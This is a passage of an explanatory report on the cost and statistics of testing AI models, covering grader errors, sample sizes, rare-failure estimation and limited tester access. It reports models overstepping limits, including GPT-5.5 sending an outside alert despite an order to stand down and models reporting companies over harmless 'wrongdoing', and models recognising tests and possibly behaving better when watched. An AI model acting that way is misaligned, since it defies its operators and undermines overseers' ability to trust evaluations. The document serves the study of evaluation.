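Gautam and colleagues directly measured how often grader models miss severe failures. Their smallest grader, with 4 billion parameters, scored 44% of severe failures as minor or as passes. Graders with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters made the same error on about 10%. However, the reference grades came from GPT-5, not from people, and when GPT-5 graded the same transcripts again, its new grades contradicted the old ones in 4% of severe cases.

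False alarms are harder to measure because people may disagree about what counts as a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17 of about 150 transcripts from Ahlqvist and colleagues at 5 or more for putting a user's wishes above the operator's instructions, while Opus 5 scored none of them above 4. Those 17 scores are either false alarms by GPT-5.6 Sol or failures that Opus 5 missed.

Some flagged behaviour is real but may not matter. Anthropic found that models sometimes tried to report a company even when its "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. The models may have been following the pattern of a familiar story, and a reviewer has to decide whether that is a failure worth fixing. Bloom's graders are also poorly suited to checking whether code works or a proof is correct, which a program or a specialist should do instead.

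### The cost of a confirmed failure

The following example is illustrative. A team buys 1,000 transcripts at $2.80 each, including grading, and 1% of them contain a real failure. The grader catches 90% of the real failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other transcripts. A person takes half an hour to check each flag, which costs $25:

| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 1,000 × $2.80 | $2,800 |
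| Real failures caught | 10 × 90% | 9 |
| False alarms | 990 × 5% | about 50 |
| Checking | about 58 flags × $25 | about $1,460 |
| **Cost per confirmed failure** | about $4,260 / 9 | **about $474** |

The grader is right about 95% of the transcripts, but because failures are rare, about five out of six flags are false alarms. It still saves a lot of money. Without the grader, someone would have to read all 1,000 transcripts to find the ten failures. Even if the price stayed at $2.80 per transcript, that would cost $2,800, or $280 per failure.

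In general, if a transcript costs c, checking a flag costs k, a share p of transcripts contain a real failure, and the grader catches a share s of the failures and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

**cost per confirmed failure = (c + k × f × (1 − p)) / (p × s) + k**

Changing the failure rate and the false-alarm rate gives:

| Transcripts with a real failure | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 20% false alarms |
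|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $3,414 | $4,524 | $8,686 |
| 1% | $364 | $474 | $886 |
| 10% | $59 | $69 | $106 |

The failure rate has the largest effect on the cost of finding a failure. When failures become ten times rarer, each one costs about six to ten times as much to find, while raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 20% multiplies the cost by about 1.8 to 2.5. Even a grader with no false alarms would only reduce the $474 to $336. Extra money should therefore usually go first to better seeds or a better tester, so that more transcripts contain a failure. A better grader becomes the priority if more than about 11% of harmless transcripts trigger a false alarm, because checking those then costs more than the transcripts.

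Missed failures add less to the cost than rarity does, but they can be more dangerous. With a grader that misses 44% of failures, the cost rises to about $746, and four or five of the ten failures go unnoticed. Measuring the grader's miss rate is also expensive. In the original example, one failure is hidden among about 940 unflagged transcripts. Reading 100 of them would cost $2,500, with only about an 11% chance of finding it.

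The $474 cost per failure also holds only if all nine failures are different. Models tend to repeat themselves when they invent scenarios, and Bloom has a setting that controls how much the scenarios vary. At a setting of 0.2, a suite of 50 tests contains ten distinct scenarios and four slightly altered copies of each. The copies help show whether a failure depends on small details, but they are a poor way to find new failures. If the nine confirmed failures come from only three underlying problems, each problem costs about $1,420 to find.

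Variety also depends on which model writes the scenarios. When Gupta and colleagues asked different models for questions to test political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4's leaned towards the Democrats more than any other model's. A team that always uses the same model to write its tests may keep missing the same situations.

### Situations the tested model recognises as artificial

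A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so a cheap test that finds no problems can be misleading. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier research in which some models voiced suspicion in 17% to 21% of automated tests. Other models may notice they are being tested without saying so. To check for this, they showed each model a Petri transcript next to one from real use and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the Petri transcript about half the time. Sonnet 4.6 chose it 10% of the time, and GPT-5.5 chose it 1% of the time.

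Their remedy is to spend more computing on each of the tester's turns. The tester drafts four possible actions and revises each one twice, while copies of the tested model criticise the drafts and choose the most realistic. This takes 32 model calls per turn instead of two, and the conversations also tend to run longer:

| Model tested | Ordinary test | Refined test | Petri's chosen as more realistic, ordinary | Petri's chosen as more realistic, refined |
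|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.93 | $19.20 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.44 | $33.80 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | $1.53 | $28.00 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.83 | $23.90 | 14% | 23% |

The refined tests cost 18 to 29 times as much as the ordinary ones, and the models could still usually tell them from real use. These prices are calculated for software that reuses stored text efficiently. The team's own software did not, and according to its logs, each test cost $30 to $79.

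The extra realism changed which failures turned up. In an ordinary test, GPT-5.5 monitored pollution at a power station and sent an outside alert despite an order to stand down. In the refined version, nobody gave such an order, the manager stayed reachable, and GPT-5.5 raised a single alert through the authorised channel. Its overall score for concerning behaviour fell in the refined tests, which suggests that some of its failures in ordinary tests came from extreme situations the tester had invented. The refined tests also drifted further from the seeds for GPT-5.5 than for the other models, but its score fell even when the test stayed on topic.

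Sonnet 4.6 clearly went along with something it should have resisted in 19 transcripts from the refined tests, compared with 4 from the ordinary tests. Each refined test cost 21 times as much, so each such transcript cost more than four times as much to find. The refined tests could still be good value, because the model refused in most of the ordinary tests the team read that came from the same seeds, and running more of them might not have exposed the problem.

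Cheaper remedies can help. Anthropic rewrote seeds and added a filter that sends unrealistic messages back to the tester, which reduced signs of test awareness by a median of 47.3% across its Claude models. But the opportunities to misbehave became so subtle that some models missed them, which made those tests useless. Another add-on, Dish, runs the tested model inside the scaffold that customers use. In coding tests, Dish raised the share of times Sonnet 4.6 chose Petri's transcript from 9% to 21%, but the share stayed at 3% or less for the other four models.

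### Do automated testers beat people?

There is little direct evidence on how automated testers compare with human testers. A fair study would give both the same budget and count the distinct failures each confirms. Gupta and colleagues, Ahlqvist and colleagues, and Gautam and colleagues did not do this, nor did they compare an automated tester with random prompts at equal cost.

Ahlqvist and colleagues compared two automated methods at similar cost. One refined each message the tester sent. The other skipped the refinement but gave the tester 235 turns instead of 30 and let it rewind and try several approaches. The worst of these attempts showed more concerning behaviour than the refined test, but it was much less realistic. For Sonnet 4.6 there were typically eight attempts to choose from, so the worst was likely to look bad. Someone who only wants to find failures therefore has a reason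 to buy more attempts, while the case for paying for realism is stronger for someone who wants to know how the model behaves in real use.

Gupta and colleagues also compared Bloom with an existing Anthropic evaluation of whether models favour themselves when acting as judges. Both ranked four Claude models in the same order. This shows that Bloom can reproduce an existing test, but the team had given it four examples modelled on that test, so the idea for the test did not come from Bloom.

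The earlier bug bounty example suggests roughly when people might be cheaper. If a human search costs $10,000 per finding, the automated tester in the worked example costs less as long as more than about one transcript in 2,200 contains a real failure. That threshold assumes that both methods find equally serious failures, that the automated tester does not keep finding the same one, and that the failure can occur in a simulated conversation. Bloom's testers generate the tools' responses, so they cannot expose a problem that depends on real software or real people.

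## Deciding how many tests to buy

The number of tests to buy depends on the claim they have to support. A team can work out the number before spending anything, whether it wants to report a score or to say that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. Testing for the claim about rare failures can easily cost 30 times as much as testing for the score.

### Scores

Suppose a system would pass a share p of all the tests a team might give it, and the team runs n of them, chosen independently at random. About 95% of the time, the observed score will be within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. Setting that distance equal to the margin of error the team can accept, m, gives

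**n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²**

The number of tests needed is highest when the pass rate p is 0.5, because p(1 − p) then reaches its maximum of 0.25. For a margin of 3 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0009, or about 1,067 tests. At $1.84 each, the average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, they cost about $1,960. A system that passes about 90% of the time needs only 384 tests for the same margin. A margin of 1 point takes nine times as many tests as a margin of 3.

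Comparing two models takes more tests than scoring one, because both scores are uncertain. A team needs about 4,400 tests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models that score around 50%. It usually needs fewer if it runs both models on the same tests.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but repeated attempts at one task are not, since a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. In the extreme case, where a model gets the same result on every attempt at a given task, 1,070 attempts at 107 tasks give no more information than 107 tests, and the margin of error is about 9.5 points. The tests also have to resemble the use that the score is meant to describe.

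### Rare failures

When failures are rare, a team may see none at all and want to know what that proves. If a system fails in a share p of uses, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, the team needs enough tests to bring that chance down to 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p**

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. At $1.84 each, those tests cost about $55,000.

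A system that meets the requirement can still fail a test plan that allows no failures. A system that fails once in 20,000 uses has only about a 22% chance of passing all 30,000 tests, and even one that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 74% chance. A plan that allows one failure requires about 47,400 tests to support the same claim.

If the developer fixes the failure instead, the earlier tests were run on a system that no longer exists, so the count should start again. But restarting gives a bad system more chances to pass. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. If the developer's fixes don't change the failure rate and the developer runs the whole test up to ten times, the system has about a 40% chance of passing.

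Measuring a rare failure rate costs far more than showing that it is below some limit, because the precision depends on how many failures the team sees. Getting within 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence takes (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96 failures. The table compares the costs at $1.84 per test:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The score is within 3 points (worst case) | 1,067 | $1,960 |
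| The score is within 1 point (worst case) | 9,604 | $17,700 |
| The failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 (none seen) | 3,000 | $5,500 |
| The failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 (none seen) | 30,000 | $55,000 |
| The failure rate is about 1 in 10,000, give or take 20% | 960,000 | $1.8 million |

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does the same arithmetic for self-driving cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the fleet could show in two months that its injury rate was no worse than human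 drivers', if nobody was hurt.

The death rate for human drivers also changes while the cars are being tested. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers also need other methods, such as simulation, and that some uncertainty may remain even then. For AI agents, money is more of an obstacle than time. Running 275 million rollouts at $1.84 each would cost about $500 million.

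### Getting a failure rate from directed tests

Directed tests find failures sooner, but their failure rate is not the failure rate in ordinary use. They stage situations that are much rarer in ordinary use, such as the pedestrian crossings in the tests by Chance and colleagues.

Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each result. The weight is how often the situation occurs in real use, divided by how often it occurs in the tests. Suppose 1% of the questions people ask a chatbot are about drug doses. A tester who expects trouble there runs 1,000 tests and makes half of them dose questions. Each dose question gets a weight of 1% / 50% = 0.02, and every other question gets 99% / 50% = 1.98. If 20 dose questions fail and nothing else does, the raw failure rate is 2%, but the weighted rate is

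**(20 × 0.02) / 1,000 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500**

A tester would need about 50,000 random questions to see 20 failures at that rate.

The estimate depends on how well the tester guessed where the failures are. If one of the other 500 questions had also failed, the estimate would have risen to about 1 in 420. The tester has measured dose failures well, but by the rule of three, 500 passes on the other questions only show that their failure rate is below 0.6%, which is 15 times the estimate for the whole chatbot.

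Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that estimating a failure rate is much harder than finding a failure. At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, they tested agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body standing. The finished agents failed too rarely to show which starting conditions were dangerous; the humanoid typically fell about once in 110,000 attempts. The team therefore used data from earlier in training, when the agents failed more often, to build a model that predicts failures.

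| Goal | Random tests | Directed tests | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The figures for finding a failure are medians across five agents. Estimating the failure rate means getting within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time. The savings are smaller for estimating the rate because an estimate has to include every important kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one. If a finished agent failed in ways that its earlier versions never did, the prediction model could miss those failures. To guard against this, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the directed ones, which at most doubles the cost.

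### Language models that fail occasionally

A language model can answer the same prompt safely many times and then give a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times.

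The team then used importance sampling to avoid generating so many answers. They made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activity, collected answers from that version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. 500 answers could be enough to estimate the probability of a harmful answer when that probability is around 1 in 10,000.

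Outside evaluators often can't use the method, because it needs access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It also estimates the risk for one prompt at a time, and that risk can change greatly with the wording. Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia less than once in a million times. For the worst of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19%.

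Choosing prompts where failures are common can also reduce the number of tests needed. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested models on school maths problems while varying the names and numbers. On one problem, about 82% of a model's failures came when a particular fraction was 2/7. The team's software learned such patterns from earlier failures, tested those values more often and reweighted the results to compensate. This cut the number of tests by a factor of 156 in the best case, but the median across 17 combinations of model and problem in the same setting was about 4.6. Each test was a majority vote over up to 24 answers, and the method may work less well on single answers because their failures are less regular.

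Newer methods adjust the sampling while the model is still answering. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers, use the model's internal activity to judge which ones are heading towards a failure, and devote more of the sampling to those. They use only the original model, so they don't need to train a second one.

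All these methods can miss a kind of failure. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), estimates can become unstable or collapse when the unsafe version rarely produces a failure that matters in the original. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over prompts often finds no trigger for the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero. A reader of *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* raised a similar objection to mixing a model with an unsafe version, as that paper does. The mixture might make one insult much more common but not another, and the estimate would then leave out the second. An evaluator who uses any of these methods should therefore spend part of the budget on ordinary random tests.

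### Forecasting failures from a small test set

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test set. They measured each test prompt's probability of producing a harmful output, including prompts that had never produced one in testing. They then extrapolated the trend in the ten highest probabilities to larger numbers of prompts.

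Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance (10⁻⁶) of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). Testing ten times as many prompts has shrunk the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase also shrinks it by a third, so the exponent is about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. A team that has tested only 1,000 prompts can therefore estimate that the riskiest of 100,000 would produce a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time.

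Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on model-written prompts meant to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of settings, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. Some errors must have been very large, because the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50.

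The forecasts took little compute because the team mostly calculated the probability of one specific sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. When the team counted any useful instructions as a failure, it had to sample at least 100 answers per prompt. A test set of 1,000 prompts would then need at least 100,000 answers.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. One possible reason is that a small test set can miss a rare kind of prompt, which the trend among ordinary prompts cannot reveal. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test set of a million prompts will probably contain none, but ten billion real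 prompts will contain about 100.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make the forecasts more accurate. That could help a developer, but a third-party evaluator has to test the model as it is. For now, a forecast is a reasonable way to decide which failures to investigate further, but a weak basis for declaring a system safe.

### When to repeat the same tests

Hugging Face estimates that running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Whether the extra runs are worth the money depends on the claim the results are meant to support.

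Showing that an agent is consistent requires running the same tests more than once. Hugging Face cites results from tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, where an agent's success rate could fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight. If the agent had a 60% chance of success on each task in each run, it would have passed only 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%, of tasks all eight times. It must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* (2026) makes a similar case for repeating safety tests, because rare failures add up when people use a model repeatedly or an agent retries a task.

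Adding new tasks usually makes an average score more precise than repeating the same tasks does. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of 50 tasks and a 10% chance of passing each of another 50. Running each task once gives a margin of error of 9.8 points. Running each task eight times reduces it only to 8.1, while running 800 different tasks once each would reduce it to 3.5.

Running 800 tasks once takes as many rollouts as running 100 tasks eight times, but someone has to write the extra 700 tasks. If each would take a person an hour to complete, they would cost $210,000 at METR's old rate of $300 per hour of task length. Repeating the original 100 tasks is better value if the claim concerns only those tasks, for example because they are a customer's own standard procedures. Eight runs then reduce the margin of error from 5.9 points to 2.1.

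### Getting a similar answer from fewer tests

Evaluators who only want to know which models are best can give every model a short, cheap test and run the full one on the leading candidates. Hugging Face describes this approach in Flash-HELM, a cheaper version of HELM, a Stanford benchmark that cost about $100,000 to run on 30 models. If a full test costs $5,000 per model and a short one costs $50, fully testing 30 models costs $150,000, while giving all 30 the short test and only the best five the full one costs $26,500. However, the short test may eliminate a model that would have done well on the full one.

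Another approach is to choose the most informative questions. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

**P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − b)))**

Here s is the model's skill, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The information an answer gives about s is a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of getting the question right. For a given a, a question is most informative when P is 50%. When P is 95%, it gives about a fifth as much information.

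The tinyBenchmarks project used this theory to shrink the general-knowledge test MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. With 100 random questions, the margin of error could be almost 10 points. The tinyBenchmarks version does better because it uses earlier models' answers to the full test, so it may be less accurate for a new model that makes different kinds of mistakes.

For agents, a simpler method is to keep only the tasks with past pass rates of 30% to 70%. This mid-difficulty filter produced the 2- to 3.5-fold reduction mentioned earlier. Agent tasks are harder to cut than fixed questions because each is a long rollout whose result can vary from run to run. If the leaderboard's cost fell by the same factor, running the remaining tasks eight times would still cost about $91,000 to $160,000.

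A smaller test can preserve the ranking and still lose the information that a safety claim needs. Suppose a benchmark has 40 easy tasks, 40 of medium difficulty and 20 hard ones:

| | Easy (40) | Medium (40) | Hard (20) | Full score | Medium tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 24 | 1 | 65% | 60% |
| Model B | 38 | 18 | 0 | 56% | 45% |

The filter ranks the models correctly but understates both scores and exaggerates the gap between them. It also removes the two easy tasks that model B failed, which may be the most worrying results in the table for a customer who wants the model for routine work. Even a smaller test that estimates the overall score to within 2 percentage points can have an error 20 times as large as a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

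### When to stop

In principle, a team should stop testing when the next test costs more than the loss it would avert on average. Suppose a product will be used a million times, and the team suspects a failure that would occur once in 10,000 uses and cost $1,000 each time. The failure would cost $100,000 in total. If it exists, the next random test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, so the test averts an average loss of $10. If the team thinks there is a 50% chance that the failure exists, the test is worth $5, more than its $1.84 cost.

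Each passed test makes the failure less likely to exist. After about 14,900 passes, the team should put the chance that it exists at about 18%. The next test is worth about $1.84, so the team should stop, having spent about $27,400. If each occurrence of the failure cost only $100, even the first test would not be worth buying. This calculation assumes that the developer can fix the failure completely and for free.

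Under the rule, the team stops at about half the 30,000 tests it would need to claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Stopping there may be sensible for a developer deciding how much to spend on its own product, but a customer or regulator who needs evidence for the claim has to pay for the remaining tests. The rule also requires putting a price on each failure, which is very hard to do for catastrophes.

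The species-search method from *STADS* avoids putting a price on failures. If n random tests have revealed f₁ kinds of failure exactly once each, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is roughly

**f₁ / n**

Suppose 10,000 tests have revealed 12 kinds of failure, five of them only once. The chance that the next test reveals a new kind is about 5 / 10,000, or 1 in 2,000. If the tests resemble real use, about 500 of the next million uses will involve a kind of failure the testers have not seen. Before testing starts, the team can decide how many such failures per million uses it will accept, then stop testing when the estimate falls below that number.

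The formula needs adjustment for directed tests, because they change how often each kind of failure appears. The result also depends on how the testers sort failures into kinds. If they group two one-off failures together, f₁ falls by two and the system looks safer. When there are no one-off failures, the formula gives zero, but the true value may be higher. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one use in a million will fail, the team would still need about 3 million tests without a failure, which would cost about $5.5 million at $1.84 each.

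## What gets left out when money and time are short

Few evaluators can afford millions of tests, and many can't afford one full run of a demanding benchmark. Instead, they usually run a simpler test, review someone else's results, stop a run early, or use fewer questions. The results then support a weaker claim, and the score alone does not show how much weaker.

### A simpler test

PaperBench, OpenAI's test of whether AI agents can replicate research papers, checks whether the agent's code looks right, whether it ran, and whether its output matches the paper's results. PaperBench Code-Dev, the cheaper version, checks only the first, so it doesn't show whether the code works. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test with the same scaffold.

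| Item | Full test | Code-Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Automated grading | $1,320 | $200 |
| Graphics processors | $360 | none |
| **Total** | **$9,680** | **$4,200** |

The $4,000 is a forecast based on Starace and colleagues' expectation that rollouts would take half as long if the agent did not have to run its experiments. They describe Code-Dev as a noisy first indication of the full score. For o1, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.48, so Code-Dev scores account for about 23% of the variation in full scores.

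A team could run the full test on eight of the 20 papers for the price of Code-Dev. The average score would be less precise, but it would still measure whether the agent can replicate research. Code-Dev makes more sense for a group that has no graphics processors, or for a quick look at a new agent.

Evaluations can also combine several shortcuts. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used only a small official subset of Code-Dev and stopped PaperBench's own scaffolds after one hour to control costs. It justified the time limit by noting that agents in the original study had improved little after the first hour. That finding came mainly from o1, and a newer model might well keep improving.

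### Reviewing instead of repeating

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to make it as dangerous as possible, because tests of the released version alone would not have shown what an attacker could turn it into.

Few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise to do this work, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI therefore invited outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating it. One of them, METR (2025), received a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial on a different model, o4-mini, and made 17 recommendations. In response to one, OpenAI fixed a biology test that had overstated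 models' performance and reran all the models on it.

A review is probably much cheaper than repeating the experiments, but it mostly covers the questions the developer chose to study. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations on drawing out the model's full abilities, but only two of the six on running additional tests. METR also asked how dangerous a model has to be to count as "High" risk. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance but did not share them.

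Once the weights were public, outsiders with enough computing could repeat the fine-tuning themselves. By then, though, nobody could take the model back.

### Stopping early

In July 2026, Axios reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often have to share a single access point with other testers, and the developer limits how much they can use it.

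A limit on tokens per minute can keep a team from finishing its tests on time, however much money it has. Suppose a team wants to make five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks, and each attempt uses 10 million tokens. The whole suite uses 3.55 billion tokens, which takes about 30 hours at a limit of 2 million tokens a minute. If four teams share the limit equally, each needs nearly five days, and a team with only three days can finish about 60% of the suite.

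Access limits can also keep a model out of a comparison. Starace and colleagues wanted to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet on PaperBench but couldn't complete the runs because of Anthropic's limits.

Stopping a test early can reverse its result. Starace and colleagues compared o1 with people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. The model led at first but mostly stopped improving after an hour, while the people started slowly and overtook it after 24 hours. On three papers, the best human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. A comparison that ended after 12 hours would probably have put the model ahead.

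Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get short windows and limited access because developers grant access voluntarily. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should happen during training, because a model can already do harm then. Earlier access would also give testers more time before release.

### Dropping questions

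Omissions are hard to trace because a test that nobody ran leaves no results. Some are known in the gpt-oss case because METR described the limits of its review. OpenAI's fine-tuning experiments covered biological and chemical risks and cybersecurity, but not AI self-improvement, the third category the company tracks. They also assumed an attacker with limited resources, and did not examine whether a biology start-up could retrain the model more extensively and then publish the result.

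Published results also concentrate on a few developers. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of evaluation results in which five companies developed 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems. The collection is not a representative sample. It covers text-based tests of single models best, so it may understate how often people run image-based tests or test groups of agents.

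Cost makes some subjects particularly easy to drop:

- **Languages.** Measuring a score to within 3 points in each of ten languages takes up to 10,670 tests, or about $19,600 at the $1.84 per test used earlier, before paying translators.
- **Long interactions.** The model rereads the history at every turn, so a conversation ten times as long can use nearly 100 times as many input tokens.
- **Trials with people.** The participants' time in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, at an assumed $20 an hour, would have paid for about 46 full runs of PaperBench.

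### Why developers may test too little

A developer pays for a test and accepts the delay it causes, but much of the harm the test could prevent would fall on other people. Suppose a $50,000 test would avert an average of $200,000 in harm, of which $30,000 would fall on the developer. The total harm averted is four times the price of the test, but the developer would lose an average of $20,000 by running it.

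Esposito and Zhang make a similar argument about companies that produce benchmarks. Let V′ be the value to society of one more dollar's worth of investment in a benchmark, and C′ the cost of that investment. Society does best if investment continues until V′ = C′. A company that captures only a share α of the value stops when

**α × V′ = C′**

In Esposito and Zhang's model, a company captures only part of the value its investment creates, so it stops investing too soon. If the value grows with the square root of the investment, a company that captures half of it will invest only a quarter of the best amount. Esposito and Zhang assume that companies capture only part of the value and do not measure how much, so their model explains why companies might invest too little but not how large the shortfall is.

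The best-known estimate of what poor testing costs comes from ordinary software. NIST's *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), a study for the US government's standards institute, surveyed 14 software developers and 277 users. They worked in or supplied two industries, transport equipment and financial services. The study then extrapolated the results to most of the US economy:

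| Annual figure | Developers | Users | Total | Users' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in the two industries | $2.7 billion | $2.5 billion | $5.2 billion | 48% |
| Cost in the US economy | $21.2 billion | $38.3 billion | $59.5 billion | 64% |
| Feasible savings in the US economy | $10.6 billion | $11.7 billion | $22.2 billion | 52% |

The national totals add up, apart from rounding. But NIST's short summary puts the cost in the two industries at $5.85 billion, while the detailed figures come to $5.18 billion.

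The estimate that users bear 64% of the cost is also uncertain. Users bore just under half of the cost in the two industries studied, and their share rose to 64% only when the study multiplied the cost per employee by 99 million workers in manufacturing and services. NIST warns that the two industries represent only 5% of the economy and that the user estimates are particularly uncertain. The total would be higher if the study had included government, households and disasters such as deaths from software failures.

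The $59.5 billion saving assumes developers find every bug at the stage where they introduce it, which NIST considers unattainable. The $22.2 billion saving assumes more realistic improvements, including users encountering half as many errors. Neither figure is an estimate of how much more developers should spend on testing.

However, the same study suggests that developers have a strong reason of their own to test, since they would receive nearly half of the feasible savings. Participants agreed that errors cost much less when found early, and makers of financial software said that failures could badly damage their reputation. AI developers can also lose customers or face lawsuits.

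These incentives work best when customers notice a failure and know whom to blame. NIST found that buyers often know less than the developer about a product's quality, and it lists vendors' limited liability as one cause of poor software. The incentives are weaker still when the victim is not a customer, such as a hospital attacked by someone using an AI model. Developers are therefore more likely to test too little for rare, severe harms to outsiders than for everyday errors.

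### Paying several times for the same run

Some of the money for evaluation is spent on repeating work. Hugging Face describes a developer that pays for a set of runs, an academic group that repeats some of them, an auditor that pays again for the versions it cares about, and a journalist who pays to spot-check the results. The later groups can rarely build on the earlier runs, because most evaluators publish only a single score instead of the result for each task.

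Hugging Face claims that using each expensive run twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined. Its own figures allow a rough check:

| Type of benchmark | Saving from shrinking the test | Saving from using each run twice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | 99% or more | 50% |
| Agent tasks | 50% to 71% | 50% |
| Training a model | about 0% | 50% |

Reusing shared results is clearly better than shrinking the test only for benchmarks that involve training. For a budget split between agent tasks and training, reuse saves more than even the best shrinking method if training takes more than about 30% of the money. The claim that reuse saves more is therefore plausible for some budgets but not in general. A team can also combine reuse and shrinking. Reuse also keeps all the results of a run, whereas a shrunken test may preserve only the ranking of the models.

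A second group can reuse a run only if it knows how the first group carried it out. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of the results in their collection do not include the name of the service that ran the model. Averaged across 31 reporting formats, only 23% of results include the token limit. Such details can change scores a lot. Evaluators have reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on the general-knowledge test MMLU because they used different testing software.

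Every Eval Ever gives evaluators a common format for recording these details and software that converts existing logs to that format. By May 2026 its collection held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything would cost between $4,000 and $370,000. They assume 1,000 short questions per benchmark, at $0.018 to $1.60 for each pairing of model and benchmark.

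This is what repeating all those runs would cost, not a saving, because nobody would otherwise have paid to repeat them all. But it leaves out the extra cost of agent tests, where sharing matters most. One expensive run of the agent benchmark GAIA costs as much as about 1,770 of the short tests at the highest price.

Researchers can already answer some questions from the collection without new runs. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results, switching from the CORE-Agent scaffold to Claude Code raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 42.2% to 77.8% but lowered that of Opus 4.1 from 51.1% to 42.2%. Anyone choosing a scaffold can use that comparison for free, while repeating the four runs would cost about $1,000.

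### Public funding and private questions

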